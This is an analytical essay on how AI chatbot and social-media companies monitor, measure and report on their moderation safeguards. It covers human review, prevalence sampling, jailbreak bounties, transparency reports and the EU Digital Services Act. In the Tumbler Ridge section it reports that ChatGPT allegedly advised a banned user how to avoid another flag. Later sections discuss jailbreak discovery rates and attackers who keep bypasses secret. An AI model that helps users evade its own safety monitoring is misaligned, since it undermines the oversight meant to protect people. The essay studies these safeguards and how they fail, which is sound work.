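Meta's strongest claims are about particular kinds of content. Meta says that in early tests on sexual solicitation, its AI systems caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and cut the error rate by over 60%. It says another system stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta also says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier technology covered about 80 languages. Coverage alone is weak evidence of accuracy, as the tests of guard models in Arabic and Hindi showed.

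Meta has reported that, on average, its language models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. The gains on sexual solicitation are far larger. If the tests are comparable, the models must have gained much less in other categories, and they may have done worse than people in some.

Employees complained to the Financial Times about wrong removals and said that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. The complaint about measurement is the most serious, because without good measurements neither Meta nor the employees can know whether the wrong removals are rare or part of a pattern. Meta rejects this criticism and says it deploys a system only after comparing its decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers.

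That comparison and the models' training both still depend on people. According to heise, the language models were trained partly on human reviewers' decisions on appeals. As people decide fewer appeals, Meta will have fewer fresh examples for training the next model and detecting the current one's mistakes. An appeal is also less useful if a similar model decides it, because the second model may make the same mistake as the first. Meta has kept people for final appeals over disabled accounts and for informing the police when the law requires it. Keeping people on these decisions is sensible because they are rare and have severe consequences, but Meta would learn little from them about ordinary mistakes. It also needs people to check random samples of routine decisions.

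### Reviewing accounts instead of answers

A chatbot company can't have a person check each classifier decision before it affects the user, but it can have people check whether an account shows a pattern of misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process for violence. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools flag an account or conversation. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and looks at the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or send the case for closer review.

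If OpenAI decides that the user's offence merits a ban, it disables the account and may ban the user's other accounts. Users can appeal. Cases that suggest serious harm outside the chat go to a smaller group of investigators, who assess the risk using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to others.

Human review of this kind can keep a mistaken block from contributing to an unfair ban, and it can lead to action on a danger that blocking answers wouldn't remove. It comes too late to help a user whose harmless question the classifier has just blocked.

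### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims included five children at her former school. Police said about 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation but did not tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public that she had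 used a second account, which its system for spotting returning offenders had missed.

Accounts differ on who decided not to alert the police. The Decoder, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed alerting them and that management decided against it. Mother Jones (2026) also attributes the decision to the company's leaders, but Fortune (2026) describes the staff as making it. In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that leaders did not act, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

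On any of these accounts, the classifier had flagged the conversations and people had read them. A more sensitive classifier wouldn't have led to a referral, because the company already knew about the case. More careful reading might not have helped either, if the rule required evidence of imminent planning that the conversations didn't contain. And if staff did want to call the police, they lacked the authority. The escalation rule limits how useful a reviewer can be, because it determines what counts as a danger and who may act on it.

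OpenAI has since changed its criteria for referring accounts. O'Leary writes that the new criteria cover users who may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. Experts in mental health and behaviour now also help to assess difficult cases.

In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary says OpenAI began working with experts on its criteria "several months ago", which suggests that the revision started before the attack. If the looser criteria were also in force before the attack, OpenAI could have found this account by rereading its earlier bans for violence. Platforms face the same problem with old labels when they change a policy, but the task here is much smaller because a company needs to reread only the cases in which reviewers considered a referral and decided against it.

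It is much less certain that a referral would have saved anyone. The province asserts in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). But eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and nobody can know what the police would have done with the information. The public can't read the conversations. British Columbia's attorney general says that OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The police say that every company they asked for information complied.

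Mother Jones later published more details, summarised by The Canadian Press (2026), but didn't describe its sources. The ban reportedly followed a discussion of attacking a real shopping mall, and ChatGPT reportedly later advised the attacker, on her second account, on how to avoid another flag. If she had named a target, the decision not to refer her is harder to defend. If ChatGPT gave that advice, the chat model was helping a banned user evade the guard layer.

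The ban ended one account, but OpenAI then lost track of the user until her name appeared in the news. O'Leary promises to improve detection of returning offenders and to periodically check the thresholds for flagging violence. A private chat has no bystanders who could report a threat, so a chatbot company's rule for calling the police matters more than a social-media platform's.

In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes use the case to argue that Canada should bring consumer chatbots under its planned online-harms law. A law could at least limit the company's discretion over the threshold, though it would still have to define how much evidence is enough.

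### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 accounts that describe violence, and ten of the users are planning an attack. Under a strict rule, the reviewers might refer three of those ten to the police, along with 0.1% of the others, or about ten people. The police would get about 13 reports, three of them about real attackers. Under a looser rule, the reviewers might refer nine of the ten and 5% of the others, or about 500 people. They would miss only one attacker, but about 500 of the 509 reports would concern people who weren't planning an attack.

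The looser rule could still be the right choice, since it might prevent six more attacks. But a mistaken report to the police is far worse for the user than a mistaken block. Officers may come to the home of a novelist, or someone who has frightening thoughts but no wish to act on them. A company that widens its criteria therefore needs reviewers with enough time and training to tell these users from people who intend violence, and the police need to know how uncertain each report is.

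Human review means that a stranger reads a private conversation, even if no referral follows. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes a conflict between public safety and freedom from surveillance by companies and governments. Many people talk to ChatGPT as they would to a therapist or a friend. OpenAI says its safety reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and are bound by confidentiality rules.

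Companies have people read chats to improve their models as well as to review safety. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate ChatGPT's answers to help improve them. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. One person who works with the prompts doubted that users know that people read their chats. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects the data must tell users.

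Contractors who rate answers can work without knowing who wrote the messages, but a warning to the police is of little use without a way to identify the user. A company could still hide the user's name from safety reviewers until they judge the risk serious. It should also tell users plainly that people may read flagged chats and, in rare cases, contact the police. Some users would then stop confiding in the chatbot, including a few whom it might have persuaded to seek help. That loss would be hard to measure because those conversations would never take place.

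## Finding the harm that the classifier missed

Human reviewers mostly read what a classifier or a user has flagged, so they seldom see harmful material that neither flagged. Social-media companies learn about some of what the classifier missed from user reports and outside observers, and they estimate how much remains by sampling. Users rarely report private chatbot conversations and outsiders rarely see them, while estimating rare harms by sampling requires reviewing a very large number of conversations.

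### Reports and outside observers

User reports often point to content that software missed, but they give a skewed picture. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, a paper on how Pinterest measures harmful content, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) note that users under-report many harms and that some don't report content they were looking for. At Pinterest, confirmed reports correlate only weakly with how much violating content people see. Reports also vary in quality. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube reviews flags from specially trained participants first because those flags lead to action more often than the average user's.

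A platform can't judge some violations without a user report. Whether a comment is bullying or a joke between friends may depend on how its target took it. Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) put bullying at 0.14–0.15% of views on Facebook, but that estimate left out every case Meta couldn't judge without more information, such as a report from the target.

When posts are public, outsiders can look for harm that moderation missed. VOX-Pol's *Forgetting the basics?* describes Facebook accounts that shared official Islamic State videos and newsletters and made little effort to evade moderation. So moderation sometimes misses even familiar material, and outsiders can find it by watching the right accounts. But researchers who seek out bad accounts can't use them to estimate how common such accounts are.

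### Estimating prevalence

Facebook (2021) called prevalence its most important metric, because it covers violations that the company missed. The formula is:

prevalence = views of content that breaks the rule ÷ all views of content

The company samples views instead of posts, so a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than one seen once. If reviewers check 100,000 sampled views and find that 80 contain nudity, the company estimates that 0.08% of all views do, give or take about 0.02 percentage points.

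Prevalence differs from the classifier's false-negative rate. Facebook (2019) explained that prevalence also includes views from before the company detected a post, views while the post waited for review, and views of posts that reviewers wrongly left up. It excludes anything the company removed before anyone saw it.

In the first half of 2026, Meta reported stable prevalence in most categories. Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose by about 0.05 percentage points on Instagram, to 0.14–0.15%, matching its rise on Facebook.

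Changes this small can come from the reviewers. Suppose nudity makes up 0.12% of views and reviewers recognise 55% of it. They will estimate its prevalence at about 0.07%. If training raises their recognition rate to 80%, the estimate will rise to about 0.10%, even though people see as much nudity as before. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a similar case, in which nudity on Instagram "appeared to increase" from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because of changes to reviewer training and workflows. Meta had largely explained the previous quarter's increases in the same way.

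Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) had also attributed a rise in violent content on Facebook to better labelling. If these explanations are right, Meta's earlier estimates were too low. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram involved no actual increase in views, but that violent content on Facebook did increase as a result of Meta's efforts to remove fewer harmless posts.

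If a company knows how often its labellers err, it can correct the estimate:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Dobi and colleagues give this correction but say Pinterest prefers to monitor the error rates and keep the main figure simple. Pinterest also periodically relabels old samples to compare estimates from before and after a change.

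Meta credits the 2026 fall in nudity to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But in March it had said that its next reports would also use AI tools to measure prevalence. If the enforcement models and the models that label the sample miss the same images, the estimate won't count those images even though people still see them. Pinterest tries to avoid this by labelling with a language model that is separate from its enforcement models, and by sending a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers.

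Rare harms are hard to measure even with good labels. In 2019, Facebook's samples for terrorism, child exploitation, suicide and self-injury, and sales of drugs and guns often contained too few violations for an estimate, and sometimes none. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition* (Rosen, 2019) therefore gives only an upper limit, that each accounted for at most 0.04% of views. If a harm's true rate were 1 in 100,000 views, that limit would be forty times the true rate.

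Pinterest samples items more often when its risk model rates them as likely violations. If it picks an item ten times as often as its views alone would justify, it gives that item a tenth of the weight, which keeps the estimate unbiased. For three policies, this made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times higher. Violations that the model rates as harmless can still enter the sample, but they are rarely picked and carry a large weight when they are. The estimate is therefore least precise for the harm that the model is worst at recognising.

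### What outsiders could count on Grok

In early 2026, users of X were asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok's account posted the results publicly, so outsiders could sample them. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 4.4 million images posted over nine days. They ran AI models on 525,000 of them, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts contained sexualised images of women.

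The Center for Countering Digital Hate classed about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, using a broader definition that included men and children. It found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. That total has a margin of error of roughly 20% either way from sampling alone, before counting any labelling errors. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used another definition and found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 images.

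These groups could establish within weeks that the problem was enormous, even if they disagreed about definitions. Grok already had weak safeguards, so this was not a subtle classifier failure. X then restricted what Grok's public account would make, but Grok's app and website still let users generate sexual content in private, where nobody outside the company could repeat the count.

Most chatbot conversations are as private as those in Grok's app, and a user who wanted harmful help won't report getting it, but the company can still sample the conversations itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the figures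 significantly.

OpenAI estimated how often users show signs of distress, not how often ChatGPT responds badly to them. For failures in real traffic, it reported only relative improvements, such as 65% fewer undesired responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its test results include absolute rates, but OpenAI chose difficult cases for those tests and says the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

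### How many conversations someone would have to read

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 breaks a rule. Someone who reads 100,000 random conversations will find one violation on average, but has a 37% chance of finding none. The chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − base rate)^(number of conversations read)

The table shows how much reading gives a 95% chance, assuming two minutes per conversation and a reader who recognises every violation.

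| Base rate | Conversations to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | about 6,000 | 200 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 10,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 100,000 hours |

If 1 in 100,000 conversations contains a violation, a reviewer working full time would need about five years to find one. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require about 100 violations, which means reviewing around 10 million conversations.

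The last row is closer to the real task. If the guard layer catches nine violations in ten, the ones it misses make up only one conversation in a million. A company with a better classifier therefore has to read more conversations to find the violations it misses.

A language model could do most of this reading. Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day. Suppose the guard layer passed three million conversations, three of which were violations, and a second model checks them all, wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in a thousand. People would have to read about 3,000 false alarms, or 100 hours' work, to find two or three violations. A large company could afford that. But a request disguised well enough to pass the guard layer may well pass the second model too. Sampling conversations that scored just below the threshold has a similar weakness, because it misses requests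 that looked entirely innocent.

### Testers, stored conversations and usage analysis

Companies also pay people to attack the guard layer before someone else does. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing before launch found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The testing included a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report.

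If testers find such flaws at a constant rate per hour, finding none in 1,000 hours is compatible with a rate of up to about three per 1,000 hours. At that rate, attackers who spent 10,000 hours in total could find as many as thirty. This is only a rough guide, because attackers may be less skilled than the testers or far more persistent. After Amazon's researchers found a narrower bypass, Anthropic opened another programme for security researchers to submit suspected cybersecurity jailbreaks. Such testing can be used to estimate how much effort a bypass takes, but not how many users have already succeeded.

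When a tester reports a new bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic could search its last 30 days of stored traffic for earlier uses. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), the company automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its software has flagged it or the law requires keeping it. If someone used the bypass six weeks ago without triggering a flag, the conversation would normally have been deleted.

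Data retention also drives away some of the people who might find problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, refused to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the foundation's private questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

Businesses in regulated industries objected too. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets customers store the data themselves. Anthropic's software still looks for misuse over time, but its warnings go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read anything. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention at all. The design makes sense for stolen passwords, because the customer wants to know about them. It is weaker if the customer's managers approve of the misuse, because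 they would receive the warning. If Anthropic's staff read none of these conversations, they also can't check a random sample for misuse that the software missed.

Researchers can also study patterns of use without reading individual conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system in which a language model summarises conversations and groups similar ones. For each group, the researchers compared how often the safety classifiers flagged a conversation with how concerning another model rated it. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the researchers found possible misses where they disagreed. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

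Some of the other 69% of conversations may have been harmless, so they weren't necessarily all misses. The comparison also treats the second model's ratings as correct. And a conversation that the classifier misses does no harm if the chat model refuses. *Clio* acknowledges that the system can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent and isn't useful for finding a single extreme case.

Anthropic has since let outsiders use the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group received summaries of about 250,000 conversations but never saw the conversations themselves. The pilot is much better suited to studying common behaviour than rare violations. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a sample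 of that size would contain two or three violations, and the system drops groups of conversations that are too small. Anthropic also redacted descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. It had good reason to, but the researchers would have learned most about what the guard layer misses from those descriptions.

Threat reports give more detail about serious misuse, but only about cases that a company has found. For example, Meta reported that it disrupted an Iranian influence operation in the last quarter of 2025, and that the operation had begun targeting English speakers that summer. These dates give an idea of how long the operation went undetected. Because the reports leave out undetected operations, a rise in the number of cases could mean more misuse or better detection.

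### Evasion in public and in private

People who evade moderation on a platform usually want an audience. A coded spelling of a slur works only if enough readers understand it, and any of them can report it or explain it to a journalist. As the spelling spreads, the platform gets more chances to notice it.

Someone who bypasses a guard layer needs no audience. Many people share their methods anyway, for status or out of curiosity, and companies learn from them. But a person who wants to keep using a bypass has good reason to hide it, because the company may close it once it is public. The methods companies know about therefore probably come disproportionately from hobbyists and researchers rather than careful criminals. A bounty helps by paying people to disclose their methods, though it is unlikely to tempt an attacker who values the access more than the money.

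Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks includes "discoverability", which is high for a method that is already widely available online and low for one that takes specialist knowledge. This is a sensible measure of how fast a method could spread, but it would understate the danger from a specialist who already has such a method and tells nobody.

### When the user is the person harmed

People are more likely to report a harm the classifier missed when the user is the one harmed. Someone who receives a dangerous answer during a crisis may complain later, or their family may complain after finding the chat history. After what it called "recent heartbreaking cases", OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its systems had sometimes failed to block content they should have. It said this usually happened because the classifier underestimated how serious the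 content was, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. It also said its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

Self-harm is also common enough to sample. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which makes this the easiest harm in the table to sample. OpenAI can therefore read a reasonable number of these exchanges and check how its model and classifiers handled them, although it notes that some risks become clear only over many messages. For this kind of harm, the platforms' combination of complaints and sampling works fairly well.

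Complaints still arrive late, sometimes after a death, and many families never see the conversations. OpenAI's parental controls don't let parents read a teenager's chats, but parents may receive a warning if OpenAI's software and reviewers detect acute distress. In April 2026, OpenAI was planning a similar feature for adults, who could name a trusted contact. These warnings could bring help sooner, but if the software misses the signs, the family hears nothing and has no reason to ask what went wrong.

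## Transparency reports and what their numbers show

Social-media platforms, and now some chatbot companies, publish part of the results of their own sampling, testing and appeals in regular transparency reports. Most of the figures are counts, such as posts removed or accounts banned. A count can rise because the moderation system has improved, because it has got worse or because more people are using the service.

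### From voluntary counts to the Digital Services Act

In 2010, Google began publishing the number of government requests it received, but YouTube and Facebook published their first full figures on enforcing their own rules only in 2018. That year, a group of academics and digital-rights organisations wrote the Santa Clara Principles, which companies could endorse without following. The principles say that a platform should, at minimum, publish how many posts and accounts it removes, tell each affected user why, and offer an appeal.

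Germany's NetzDG required platforms that received more than 100 complaints a year about illegal content to report on them every six months. For the first half of 2018, YouTube and Twitter each reported complaints about more than 200,000 items, while Facebook reported complaints about roughly 1,700. Facebook had a separate, hard-to-find form for NetzDG complaints, and its report left out complaints that users made through the ordinary report button. Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million in 2019 for incomplete reporting.

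The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which largely replaced the NetzDG, goes much further. Since February 2024, every "intermediary service", a broad category that includes hosting services and search engines, has had to publish a report at least once a year. The largest must report every six months. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists "the accuracy and rate of error" of automated moderation among the reports' contents.

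At first, each company chose its own format. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, found that LinkedIn used the category "Illegal or harmful speech" and Facebook used "Hate speech", while Pinterest named the specific laws that content allegedly violated. Common templates took effect in July 2025, and companies published the first reports based on them in February 2026.

A template makes figures easier to compare but doesn't ensure that they are accurate. In the *Rutgers Law Record*, Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long regarded platforms' reports as more public relations than accountability. Zornetta counts compulsory audits among the DSA's most significant innovations because outsiders otherwise can't verify what platforms disclose.

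### Accuracy figures from different kinds of sample

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first standardised reports from eight large platforms. The template requires overall figures for accuracy, precision and recall (the detection rate). The table shows what some of the platforms reported. The last column can be calculated from the other three if a platform measured them all on the same set of items.

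| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under about 1% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

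The calculation is:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision)

TikTok's figures fit together only if about 96% of the items it tested broke its rules. Ordinary videos can't break the rules that often, so TikTok probably tested items that its software or users had already flagged. If so, unflagged violations could not count as misses. Facebook's figures fit a test set with few violations, which is much closer to what people post. Facebook's recall may be far lower than TikTok's only because its test was harder and more realistic.

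Accuracy is also a poor measure when violations are rare, as they are on Facebook. Facebook's software missed nearly half of them, but its accuracy still rounds to 100% because almost all the content was harmless.

Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy can't all come from the same items. With that precision and recall, accuracy would have to be at least 88%, even allowing for rounding. Snapchat may have averaged each measure separately across countries or types of content.

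Taken literally, YouTube's reported recall means that its software caught about one violation in 670. That seems inconsistent with the extensive automated moderation described in the same report, so YouTube probably defined recall in an unusual way.

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to break accuracy down by official EU language, which could expose the kind of gap that Sabadin and colleagues found. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, but X covered only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, so readers can't tell from a figure for Belgium whether a classifier works worse in Dutch than in French. Pinterest gave no breakdown.

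A guard classifier's developer could fill in the same template and produce equally puzzling numbers. An accuracy figure should come with a description of the test set, including how the developer chose the items and how many broke the rules.

### A public database of decisions

When a platform removes or restricts a post, the DSA requires it to send the user a "statement of reasons". Platforms also submit these statements, without personal details, to a public database that the Commission has run since September 2023. The eight platforms submitted 630 million statements for the second half of 2025.

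The database and the reports should describe the same decisions, so Trujillo and colleagues compared them. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service, Facebook's two totals were close, at 184 million in the database and 172 million in the report. Snapchat's total was much lower in the database (0.69 million) than in its report (19.8 million), as was LinkedIn's (0.15 million and 4 million).

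Some of this gap may be legitimate, because the DSA doesn't require a statement of reasons for bulk commercial spam. Mislabelling alone can't explain the gap, because Snapchat submitted only about 2.4 million statements of all kinds. Even if every one of them covered an own-initiative action, most of those actions would still have no statement.

X's report listed 20.9 million own-initiative actions, but the database contained none of them. X submitted about 218,000 statements to the database, nearly all about synthetic media. It labelled practically all of these decisions as made without automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X made them on the day the content appeared. Half of the statements arrived more than 30 days after the decision, despite a legal duty to submit them "without undue delay". X's report, however, was among the best of the eight for quality,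 so the researchers suspect that separate teams produced the report and the statements.

Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no database entries as fully automated. Anyone measuring how often software makes moderation decisions would get different answers from the reports and the database.

The database also has gaps that better compliance wouldn't close. *Trading nuance for scale*, another study of it, points out that platforms have no duty to state the language of the content they moderated. Hundreds of millions of records can show what a platform says it did, how fast and on what grounds. But the records don't contain the posts themselves, so researchers can't check whether decisions were right or calculate an error rate.

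### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub how many accounts it banned, how many users appealed and how many appeals succeeded. The first three rows of the table give these figures for the first half of 2026 and, from Anthropic (2026), for the previous half-year. The percentages are calculated from these figures.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
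|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals (overturn rate) | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold and the overturn rate more than tripled, but these figures don't show that Anthropic had become much more aggressive or much less accurate.

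If every reversal was justified, at least 0.37% of the bans in early 2026 were mistakes. The true share may be higher because, as on YouTube, some people with a good case never appeal. The overturn rate gives a rough maximum of 10.6%, if wrongly banned users appeal at least as readily as others and reviewers recognise every mistake. So between 42,000 and about 1.2 million bans could have been wrong.

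For the previous half-year, the same reasoning gives a range of 0.12% to 3.3%. The two ranges overlap, so Anthropic's bans may have become more accurate, become less accurate or stayed the same. Even these limits are approximate, because some of the appeals and reversals in one period probably concern bans from the period before. Anthropic warns banned users that its replies are slower than normal. Reviewers may also have become more lenient, or one faulty sweep of accounts may have produced thousands of successful appeals at once.

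The counts are even less informative about guard classifiers. Anthropic's reasons for banning an account include repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, and opening the account from a country it doesn't support. Someone who used Claude for homework from an unsupported country could lose their account without triggering any safety classifier. Anthropic doesn't break down the bans by reason, so much of the increase could come from a campaign against such accounts. Growth in the number of users could also explain some of it.

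The ban count leaves out the most common effects of a guard classifier. For example, it doesn't include a biologist who gets a weaker model fifty times a day but keeps their account.

Anthropic gives more detail on child safety. In the first half of 2026, it made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known abuse material and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. So a company can report a classifier's results separately from those of other tools.

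Comparing the figures over time is misleading here too. The figure for the previous half-year, 5,005, is for "pieces of content", while the newer one is for reports. One report can contain several pieces of content, so it would be wrong to say that the number of reports tripled.

OpenAI explains in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that it classifies warnings to users as suspensions of service. It also counts each action separately, so removing one item and closing its owner's account counts as two actions. If reported suspensions doubled, a reader couldn't tell whether more people had lost access or more had received a warning.

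### Where European law stops

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "those aspects" of its Claude.ai service that fall within the DSA. Anthropic describes its classifiers in the overview, but treats the protections built into Claude as background that also applies to features the DSA doesn't cover. Any error rate in the accompanying tables would therefore apply only to moderation of the covered features, not to the whole guard layer.

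The DSA is hard to apply to chatbots because legislators wrote it for companies that store, transmit or help people find other people's content, while a chatbot company's model generates its own. The law still fits some parts of a chatbot, such as web search or a page where users share conversations. In an earlier report, OpenAI listed closing accounts, disabling links to shared chats and blocking particular search results among its moderation actions.

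The heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Anthropic said its number was "well below" that threshold for the six months to October 2025. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU when the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The six-month average had reached 185.6 million by the end of September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

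From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including illegal content and harm to minors or to users' mental health. It must also pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, adds that OpenAI must assess the risks before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on them. A major change to the guard layer might require such an assessment.

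It is still unclear whether these duties cover ordinary conversations. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". The designation lets the Commission investigate the functions behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system", but the announcement doesn't say whether the chat function is such a system.

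Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case that the designation covers more than search. They also point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, drawing on reporting by Politico, reads the designation more narrowly. On that reading, a request for the names of election candidates is covered, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. The full decision wasn't public at the time. OpenAI's response, quoted in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, mentions only "ChatGPT search".

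On the narrow reading, the stricter duties would apply to the guard classifier only when ChatGPT searched the web before answering, which is odd because the same classifier could check the same question without a search. The broader reading makes more sense for safety, since the user gets an answer from the same model with or without a search, but the Commission would have to adopt it and probably defend it in court.

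The label also affects which error rates must be reported. Article 42 of the DSA, in the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires "very large online platforms" to report accuracy by language. That requirement doesn't mention search engines, although the next paragraph, on user numbers, names both. As a search engine, ChatGPT would still have to give general information on the accuracy of its automated moderation, but it would be exempt from the breakdown by language, the most useful requirement for finding gaps between languages.

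The public will also have to wait until 2028 for ChatGPT's audits. According to the European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports*, companies must publish them only from the second year of their duties. Access for researchers may be slow too. Germany's regulator received eight applications for access by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six of them (PPC Land, 2026).

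California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither law requires them to disclose classifier error rates. A developer can comply by describing its classifiers as a safeguard, without reporting how often they block harmless questions or miss dangerous ones.

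### Safeguards that users can't see

Complaints and appeals can reveal mistakes only if people know they have been affected. Anthropic has apologised for launching Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakened answers about AI research without notifying users.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard affected only about 300 requests in every million, but users could not tell whether theirs were among them. A researcher who got a poor answer might have blamed the model or a badly worded question. Anthropic relies partly on user reports to find wrong blocks, and users almost never report mistakes by a safeguard they can't see. A report that listed only complaints and successful appeals would make such a safeguard look nearly perfect, however many mistakes it made.

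Platform users have argued for years about the same problem, which they call "shadow banning": making someone's posts harder to find without telling them. Platforms had reason to keep these restrictions secret, since a spammer who learns of one can open a new account. But people whose audience suddenly shrank couldn't tell whether the platform had penalized them or their posts had just drawn less interest. Many suspected political motives but could neither prove nor rule them out.

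The DSA now requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they demote content, as well as when they remove it. In 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled that X had broken this rule by limiting the visibility of Danny Mekić's account without properly explaining why. Mekić, a Dutch user, had to go to court to get an answer. The rule protects content that users provide, though, so it doesn't obviously cover a chatbot that gives a deliberately weaker answer.

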